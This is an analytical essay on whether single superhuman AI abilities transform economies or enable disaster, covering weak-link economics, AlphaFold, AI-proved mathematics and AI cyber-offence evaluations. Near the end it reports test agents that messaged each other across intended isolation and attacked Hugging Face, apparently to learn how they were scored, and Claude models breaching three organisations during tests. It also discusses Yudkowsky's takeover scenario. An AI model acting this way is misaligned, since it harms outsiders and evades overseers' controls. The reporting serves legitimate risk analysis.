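A peak-based rule is therefore right for a system that looks for proofs and mostly wrong for one that runs a hospital. But a hospital does have some best-shot tasks. If nobody can explain a patient's symptoms, one doctor or AI that thinks of the right rare disease may be enough, provided a test can confirm it. With the drug compound, finding a candidate is a best-shot task, but getting it to patients is not.

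### Hard problems and ways around them

In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang argue that AI's effect is limited by its hardest problems. They imagine an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the economy might only double, because people still want buildings. The constant-elasticity formula gives nearly the same answer. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98 times its old level. An elasticity of 2 would raise output about 30-fold, but think-pieces are too poor a substitute for buildings for that value to be realistic.

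Ramani and Wang find the same problem inside research. If AI can summarise scientific papers but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes, the next paper has to wait for the pipetting. They also point to knowledge that experts have never written down, and to laws and interests that keep existing technology out of use. London still pays its Underground drivers nearly twice the national median, although equipment that could replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. Some of the essay's technical evidence is out of date. They took OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time as a sign of limits, but OpenAI has since released it. The argument about housing, healthcare and transport has aged better, because better language models do little to get houses built.

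Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, agrees that a system works only as well as its worst components, but he expects some of those components to improve suddenly. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* describes researchers who used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, careful summaries of medical evidence. The work took two days instead of about 12 work-years, and the AI was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not email scientists for unpublished data or open supplementary files, so an expert had to handle the last few cases. The AI's effect was still substantial, because a weakness that a person can make up for in a few hours limits a system much less than one that nobody can fix.

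Mollick borrows the term *reverse salient* from the historian Thomas Hughes for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Mollick's example is slide presentations. AI models could already summarise a book well, but they had to build each slide by writing computer code, which produced dull slides. When Google's image generator became good enough to draw a whole slide as a picture, the models' skill at summarising became much more useful.

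Simple arithmetic shows why such jumps can be so large. Suppose a report takes ten hours of analysis and ten hours of slide-making. If AI cuts the analysis to six minutes, the job takes 10.1 hours, about half the original time. If it later cuts the slide-making to six minutes, the job takes 12 minutes, about 50 times faster than before. Both improvements save the same amount of time, but the second speeds up the whole job far more. An observer who saw only the first could easily conclude that the AI's great strength was not very important.

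Mollick also expects AI companies to work on whichever weakness is holding AI back, as they did with mathematics. But they can't fix every bottleneck. Even if AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, the number of approvals may hardly change, because clinical trials still need patients and time.

People can also reorganise production around a strong input instead of waiting for the weak ones to improve. Brooks makes this objection to Hirshleifer's island. An owner whose neighbour builds no dyke can put one around his own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. The weak link then no longer limits him, but he has to build a longer dyke. On a square island split between two people, it would be 1.5 times as long as a dyke along his coast alone.

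Jones and Tonetti's model treats "till the soil" as one task that farmers can do by hand, with an ox or with a tractor, and assumes that they will choose the cheapest way. The best method therefore decides how well each task gets done, while the weakest tasks limit the harvest. A strong AI can have a large effect if it provides a new way to do the task that was limiting the rest. Railways, by contrast, did little for growth because canals and roads were nearly as good, according to the economic historian Robert Fogel, whom Ramani and Wang cite.

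Reorganisation takes time, so the elasticity may be low over months and much higher over decades. Estimates based on past machines may therefore understate what firms will eventually do with AI. But unlimited improvement in one task can produce unlimited output only if the elasticity is at least 1, and the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are all below that.

### Whether destruction depends more on the peak

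Jones thinks weak links may delay AI's benefits but hasten its dangers. If an economy is a chain, someone can do enormous damage by breaking one link. His example is a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The same AI might add little to economic growth.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, model this asymmetry as a game. The attacker wins by taking at least one target, while the defender has to hold them all. In one version, each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the resources spent there. Suppose there are four targets, and keeping them all is worth five times as much to the defender as taking one is to the attacker. In equilibrium, the defender spends five times as much as the attacker on each target, and so has a 5/6 chance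 of holding each one. But its chance of holding all four is only (5/6)⁴, or about 48 per cent, so the attacker wins slightly more than half the time.

In another version, whoever spends more on a target is certain to win it. In theory, the attacker then chooses at most one target at random, and student volunteers playing as attackers did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The defender can still make a net gain if the targets are valuable enough. With the same stakes as before, the attacker gains nothing on average and should refrain from attacking 20 per cent of the time.

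A saboteur can also keep trying and may need only one success, whereas a hospital has to work every day. If an attacker tries once a day and the defender has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of at least one breach is 31 per cent over a year and 97 per cent over ten years.

These results depend on how the targets are arranged. If the four defences stand one behind another, the attacker has to get past all of them. With a one in six chance of getting past each, the attacker succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. Varian describes a city with several walls, of which only the highest matters. Defence is then a best-shot task, so one superhuman defensive ability could be enough to protect the city. Backups have a similar effect, because breaking a link does little harm if a spare can replace it.

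An attack can also be a chain in which every step must succeed. Suppose it has five steps and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each. A single attempt succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, but at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds 96 per cent of the time. If one step instead works only once in 10,000 tries, 100 attempts have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of success. As in Coey's model, an AI would therefore help most at the step where people do worst.

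Destruction therefore tends to depend more on the peak than running an economy does, because one success may be enough and the attacker may not care about failures that harm other people. But searching for a proof or a compound depends on the peak in much the same way, while an attack on well-layered defences does not. An attacker also can't rely on making 100 attempts if a failed one usually leads to arrest, or reveals a flaw that the defender then repairs.

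## What followed superhuman play, protein structure prediction and mathematics

AI passed the best human experts at some tasks years ago, so we can look at what happened next. Chess and Go, protein structure prediction, and mathematics are good test cases because the superhuman ability in each is fairly clear. None has transformed society so far, but the reasons differ, and mathematics has had very little time.

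### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in 2016. No person now has a realistic chance against the best programs in either game. The games themselves have changed a great deal. Professionals prepare with programs, moves that experts used to dismiss have become fashionable, and tournament organisers have to watch for hidden phones.

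Superhuman play changed hardly anything outside the games. Owning the world's strongest chess program doesn't help anyone win an election or a war, and making it ten times stronger wouldn't either. Superhuman ability at a task gives power only if other important things depend on that task.

DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, went on to build AlphaFold, and what it learned about building AI may well have helped. The research behind AlphaGo may therefore have mattered beyond Go, but skill at Go contributed nothing to biology.

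### Predicting the shapes of proteins

Predicting protein shapes is a much better candidate for a powerful ability, because so much of biology and medicine depends on them. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that helps determine what the protein can do, such as which other molecules it can attach to. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Finding the shape of one protein by experiment, however, can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have determined about 130,000 different structures, which cover less than 0.1 per cent of the proteins with known sequences.

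The protein folding problem was to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, too many to try one by one. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, relies heavily on evidence from evolution. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. Positions in the chain that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein, and many such clues rule out most shapes.

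Every two years since 1994, teams have competed at CASP to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The main score, out of 100, measures the share of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions, and the judges treat 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 at CASP14 in 2020. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

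AlphaFold 2 is clearly superhuman at predicting a protein's shape without an experiment, since no expert comes close. Its advantage over experts with a laboratory is mostly speed and price. In July 2021 DeepMind released about 365,000 predicted structures for free, including those of almost every human protein. A year later the free database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that scientists had sequenced.

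### What biologists did with the predictions

The release was sudden and unexpected, so economists can treat it almost like an experiment. Hill and Stein studied about 570,000 biologically important proteins, of which only 8 per cent already had a structure determined in the laboratory. AlphaFold's predictions added little to what biologists knew about that 8 per cent, but a lot to what they knew about the rest. Hill and Stein compared how much research each group attracted before and after July 2021, leaving out papers that reported new structures. Research on the two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and should have continued to do so if AlphaFold had made no difference.

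Instead, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the solved ones, and the gap reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that an unrelated development caused the shift. The rise is 7 to 17 per cent if we also count proteins as solved when they were broadly similar to one already solved.

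These figures are relative, so they don't show that biologists made more discoveries in total. If each group of proteins had been getting 100 papers a year, and biologists moved ten papers' worth of work from the solved proteins to the unsolved ones, the unsolved group would get 110 papers and the solved group 90. That is a relative rise of 22 per cent with no increase in the total. AlphaFold has changed which proteins people study, but it is less clear how much it has increased the total amount of research.

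Hill and Stein describe one discovery that shows how a prediction can help. The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her team knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 joins with two other sperm proteins to recognise Bouncer, and their further experiments supported the idea. AlphaFold's clue was valuable to this team because they had already spent years on the problem and could run the experiments.

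Experimenters still deposit about as many protein structures in the main public database as before, even though AlphaFold does a similar job for almost nothing. Many now use a predicted shape as the starting point for interpreting their own measurements. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that among proteins with no similar solved structure, the share of projects that began from a template rose by 21 percentage points, and that by the end of the period more than half of these structures used a template from AlphaFold. Hill and Stein add that some of the continuing laboratory work may be inefficient, because established scientists may prefer to keep doing what they trained to do.

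Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a much larger effect on individual scientists. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than the baseline in structural biology. But their total publications rose by only 2.5 per cent, and those of laboratories by 5.1 per cent. Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, acknowledges that Google DeepMind commissioned and supported it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish strict causation. Hill and Stein cite evidence that structural biologists who were already highly productive were more likely to take up AlphaFold. That may be why its users submit so many more structures even though the field's total has hardly changed.

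The two studies at least agree that AlphaFold encourages work on less familiar proteins. But Mohnen and Gans found that experimental structures showing proteins in new conformations or interacting with other molecules became more common, while those from new protein families or with novel folds became less common. These results may be compatible, because a protein can be new to the laboratory and still belong to a well-known family. Mohnen and Gans worry about that second trend because today's experiments provide the training data for later AI systems.

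AlphaFold may come close to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "narrowly transformative" level within structural biology, since nobody could now withdraw the 200 million protein structures it has made freely available. But it has not led to anything like an industrial revolution, or even to a measurable change in medicine.

### From a structure to a drug

People expected the greatest benefits in drug development. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so an early step is to test which molecules stick to it. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in these tests on previously unsolved proteins in the three years after the release. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies leave many of their tests unpublished, so Hill and Stein could have missed a modest rise.

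Hill and Stein doubt that scientists had already worked out the shapes of all the proteins worth targeting, because an American research programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of them. They think it more likely that a protein's shape is not enough to start a drug project if biologists know little else about the protein.

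An older case shows that developing a drug takes more than knowing a protein's structure. In 1989, scientists published the structure of HIV-1 protease, an enzyme that the AIDS virus uses to multiply. Other experiments had already shown that the virus could not produce infectious particles without it, so drug companies had good reason to try to block it. The structure revealed a well-defined pocket, and chemists designed molecules to fit it. After tests in animals and people, American regulators approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in 1995. Six years was exceptionally fast compared with the usual 10 to 15, and reflected the urgency of the epidemic.

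A predicted structure helps with some parts of this process much more than others.

| Question | Help from a predicted structure | How people find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the protein do, and is it involved in the disease? | Some clues | Experiments in cells and animals |
| How does the protein move? | Limited, since AlphaFold 2 gives a static shape | Further experiments and simulations |
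| Which molecules attach to it? | Often a lot, by narrowing the search | Laboratory tests |
| Is the drug toxic? | Little | Animal studies and human trials |
| Does it help patients? | Almost none | Human trials |
| Can a factory make it reliably? | Almost none | Chemical and industrial development |

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and finding the target's structure takes one of them. Predicting the structure instantly would then save at most a year. The prediction would matter more if it made possible a project that nobody could otherwise have started, just as the AI in Coey's model adds the most at the step where people nearly always fail.

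Evidence on clinical use is still limited. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles, but they found no significant increase for the researchers or laboratories that used it. Research cited in a clinical article may also still be far from producing a treatment.

Other AI systems choose which protein to target or design the drug itself, and some of the resulting drugs have reached patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug intended for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose over 12 weeks by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 who took a placebo.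 That is encouraging, but the groups were tiny, the ranges of uncertainty overlapped and the trial was mainly a test of safety. AI had also helped with two different steps, and doctors still had to recruit, treat and measure the patients.

The lack of an approved drug is weak evidence about AlphaFold's eventual value, because the database was only five years old in 2026 and a new drug usually takes at least ten years. But it is evidence against the idea that solving one central problem in biology would produce cures quickly.

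### Did AlphaFold test Yudkowsky's scenario?

In Yudkowsky's protein scenario, which Bostrom borrowed, an AI goes from protein folding to molecular nanotechnology by way of mail-order DNA. The original chapter, Yudkowsky (2008), put the time this might take at "imaginably, on the order of a week". AlphaFold 2 solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and nobody has molecular nanotechnology yet, which may seem to refute him.

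However, AlphaFold did not do what his first step requires. He wrote of cracking the folding problem "to the extent of being able to generate DNA strings" whose proteins would fill specific roles in a complex chemical interaction. That means designing a sequence to do a particular job, whereas AlphaFold predicts the shape of a sequence it is given. His AI would also have to design many proteins that work together as a primitive machine and follow instructions from outside, perhaps sent as sound vibrations. A good predictor can help check whether a proposed protein would fold as intended, but it can't determine which parts such a machine needs.

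Design is easier than prediction in one way, because a designer can choose sequences that fold unusually reliably, while a predictor has to deal with whatever evolution produced. Scientists have had considerable success with design, and David Baker received the other half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. People now have excellent prediction and useful design but still no machine of the kind Yudkowsky described, which is some evidence that the remaining steps are hard. Parts that fold correctly must still meet, fit together and keep working in a liquid full of other molecules.

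The timetable also allows hardly any experimental feedback. Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories promised to deliver within 72 hours. At that speed, a week is long enough for only two orders if the second depends on the results of the first. The AI would therefore have to get a completely new kind of machine right almost at the first attempt.

The best defense of Yudkowsky is that he was writing about a vastly superhuman mind, and AlphaFold is nothing like one. He supposed that it might think a million times faster than a person, so a week would give it more than 19,000 years of thought. He presented the protein route only as one he had thought of himself, and expected that such a mind might find a better one. He also described the challenge as chaining capabilities together, as a hacker combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer. AlphaFold cannot plan, order DNA or deceive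 anyone, so its record can't show what a superintelligence could do.

I think this reply succeeds in defending Yudkowsky.

It also makes Yudkowsky's scenario an even weaker example of one capability being enough, because the AI would need thousands of years of thought as well as skill at planning and deception. His timeline begins when the AI "first became able to solve the protein folding problem", which makes folding sound like the last capability it needed. Events since 2020 give us good reason to doubt that.

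### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics needs no patients, factories or laboratory animals, and finding a proof meets most of the conditions for a best-shot task. AI systems have also improved at mathematics extremely quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, according to the news site QbitAI. AI has also begun to answer questions that mathematicians could not, which is more important because the FrontierMath problems have known answers.

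The most famous case is in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys them can break down. A proof from an unreleased OpenAI model shows that it can. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

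It is less clear how much of the achievement was the model's own. Human mathematicians were already close to a solution. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's paid service. The model failed on thousands of the problems, but those failures matter little when each success in the search is valuable and somebody can recognise it.

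### How much of the mathematics is right

Recognising success has been difficult. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also invalidated two others that relied on it, and it revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found only seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

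In late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a computer-checkable translation into Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs without a Lean translation. The withdrawal rate of 0.4 per cent (three out of 722) is a poor guide to the true error rate until experts have read far more of the manuscripts.

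Even a Lean check covers only the statement and proof in the code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The answer is therefore probably right, but the paper may contain an argument that no computer has checked.

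Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding those papers was useful, but it is a different ability from solving open problems.

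Correct proofs may still be hard to use. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they had learned very little from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof, although they believed it was technically correct. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Learning little from a proof matters because mathematicians often get more from its methods than from the answer. The amount of reading is also a problem, since one expert spending a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need almost 14 years.

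AI may soon also help with this, by translating more proofs into Lean or explaining them better. For now, AI produces mathematics faster than people can absorb it. On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it, so outside mathematicians cannot judge whether it is right.

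### Effects outside mathematics

Reports up to late November 2026 describe possible uses for these results, but no actual ones. Buckmaster thinks a deeper understanding of the Navier–Stokes equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. But engineers were already using the equations every day before the proof. Physicists also already rely on Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match their measurements.

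Another of OpenAI's October claims, that its model has disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, could have more practical importance. The hypothesis is a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof is correct, some tasks in fields from biology to database management may have faster solutions than experts thought, though those solutions could still be too slow to use.

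A few months without practical effects is only weak evidence that none will come. Suppose ten of the new results will eventually have an important use, each after a random, exponentially distributed delay that averages 20 years. The chance of seeing no uses in the first three months is about 88 per cent. After five years it would be about 8 per cent, so a lack of uses by then would be much stronger evidence. Some delays are far longer. Leonhard Euler published the theorem behind RSA encryption in 1763, and RSA's inventors presented their method in 1977.

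A different mathematical discovery could have effects almost immediately. Much of the encryption that protects online communication is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to find the prime factors of very large numbers on an ordinary computer. If an AI found a fast method, its owner might need only ordinary programming skills and intercepted messages to read many secrets. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. Encryption methods that don't rely on factoring are already available, so the damage would depend partly on how many organisations had switched to them.

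## Cyber offence, biological weapons and persuasion

People who think a single superhuman ability could cause a disaster usually worry more about breaking into computers, making biological weapons and persuading people than about factoring large numbers. The evidence on these three is very uneven. Testers have measured AI's hacking skills in detail, and criminals already use AI to hack. For biological weapons, the best evidence is one laboratory trial with novices. AI has done very well in persuasion experiments, but it is much less clear that it could swing an election.

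### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking skills with puzzles and "cyber ranges". In a puzzle, the model must exploit a weakness in one system to find hidden text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

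One of the ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

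If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3 per cent success rate at each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4 per cent to finish 6 in 10. So a small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of complete attacks. The steps were probably not equally hard, though. If they had been, the earlier version should have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22, which suggests that it failed mostly at later steps.

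Ten attempts are too few to compare the two versions precisely. If they were equally good and finished nine attempts between them, the later one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18 per cent of the time. "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier version never finished it, and the later one finished 3 of 10 attempts.

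AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the upper limit of the model's ability.

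These ranges were easy targets because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that it took five months to build and that AISI had expected no public model to finish it in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.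 GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, and all the runs attacked the same network. That network also differed from most real ones, as Help Net Security explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Most importantly, no security team was watching it. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked recent security updates. AISI had turned off one Windows protection and the models' own safeguards. A setup mistake let the models reach internal machines from the start, although the models had no passwords for them.

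Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. AISI considers its results a minimum, because larger budgets or a human guide could improve them.

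These tests show that AI can do expert work very cheaply. They don't establish superhuman skill in the strict sense, because none of them pitted AI against the world's best hackers.

### How many skills hacking takes

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), by Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, claims superhuman performance in hacking. Most of them work for the security company Alias Robotics. They report that their AI agent solved a set of hacking puzzles 11 times as fast overall as people did, and was 774 times as fast at working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. But people were about twice as fast at breaking codes, and somewhat faster at exploiting flaws in compiled programs.

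Even the overall 11-fold advantage is doubtful, because the recorded times are probably a poor measure of effort. People took almost ten days in total on the puzzles labelled "Very Easy" and about three hours on those labelled "Insane". Without the very easy puzzles, the agent's advantage falls to 3.8-fold, and people were faster than the agent on the two hardest groups. Newer models may well be better at these puzzles, but the results show that an AI's abilities can be uneven even within hacking.

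An attack on a whole network needs several of these skills and others. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on AISI's earlier ranges, describes them as tests of "chaining heterogeneous capabilities". In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they learned from different machines and repaired their own tools. They would probably have failed if they had been skilled only at finding flaws and unable to plan.

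The best evidence for dangerous hacking by AI comes from general-purpose models rather than systems with one narrow skill.

### One opening, many steps

An attacker may need only one badly protected system to get in, but still has to find the valuable systems, take control of them and avoid being stopped.

Suppose an organisation has k possible openings, each of which works with probability q, and the attacker then has to complete r more steps, each with probability p. If these are all independent, the attack succeeds with probability

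[1 − (1 − q)^k] × p^r.

| Attacker | Chance of getting in | Chance of completing ten more steps | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker (q = 0.02, p = 0.8) | 64% | 11% | 7% |
| Better at openings (q = 0.04, p = 0.8) | 87% | 11% | 9% |
| Better at later steps (q = 0.02, p = 0.95) | 64% | 60% | 38% |

The table assumes 50 possible openings. The attacker already gets in more than half the time, so doubling the success rate at each opening helps only a little. Reliability over the ten later steps matters far more, which is why AISI's results on whole networks are more worrying than its results on puzzles.

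The many steps also give the defender many chances to catch the attacker. If a security team has a 10 per cent chance of doing so at each of the ten later steps, the best attacker's chance of success falls from 38 to 13 per cent. The defender now has the advantage the attacker had at the beginning, of needing to succeed only once. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so they left out one of the main reasons real attacks fail.

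Attackers who don't care whom they hit also have the advantage of being able to try many targets. If a cheap automated attack has a 1 per cent chance against each of 1,000 organisations, it will succeed against about ten, but a spy who needs one particular organisation's files still has only a 1 per cent chance. Cheap AI hacking is therefore likely to help ordinary criminals sooner than it helps anyone who has to break into a single well-defended target.

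### Intrusions outside the laboratory

Several governments reported attacks in late 2026 that apparently involved AI. In Canada, attackers broke into the system that exporters use to apply for permits. The breach affected about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026). The system was back after about three days. According to Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*, the documents may be sensitive because nearly 3,500 of the more than 5,700 permit applications in 2025 concerned munitions. Officials have not explained why they think the attackers used AI.

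The European Commission had to shut down several applications after detecting an attack on 22 October, and most stayed offline until 19 November, according to Infokava's summary of an Associated Press report, *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*. In November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Benefit and pension payments continued, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham blamed AI tools, but investigators had not finished their work.

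The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many use software, written by security professionals to test their own defences, that lets an AI model plan an attack, run ordinary hacking tools and adjust to the results. But Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC found these attacks exploit no new weaknesses and the tools do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. The attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks without much changing what attackers want.

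This is poor evidence that superhuman skill causes the damage. AI of ordinary ability can do a lot of harm if it attacks thousands of targets and many have weak passwords or old software. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of real accounts.

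AI agents have also broken into real systems that nobody had told them to attack. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. The research organisation METR investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

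In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious package from one model had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. These cases show that strong AI hacking skills can harm outsiders even when no criminal is involved. But the companies had supplied the computing power and assigned the hacking tasks, so the agents did not have to arrange either themselves.

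### Restricted access and better defences

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The company said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If such limits work, an attacker may know that a model has the skills needed for an attack but be unable to use them.

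Restrictions on access will probably not work for long. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the best private ones, so Haigh expects some to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. Criminals can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and some already buy access to private models from illegal resellers. Restricting access is still useful if defenders use the extra months to fix their systems.

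The same models can help them do that. AISI tried several recent models on its own systems, and each found something worth fixing. In a two-year contest run by the American research agency DARPA, AI systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in software. The finalists found 54 of 70 (77 per cent) and repaired 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A year earlier, the teams had found 37 per cent.

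That left 27 flaws unrepaired. An attacker may need only one, but has to find it first. An attacker with the same tools would find only the 11 that the finalists had found and failed to repair. The other 16 would be a danger only if the attacker had better or different tools, or tried harder.

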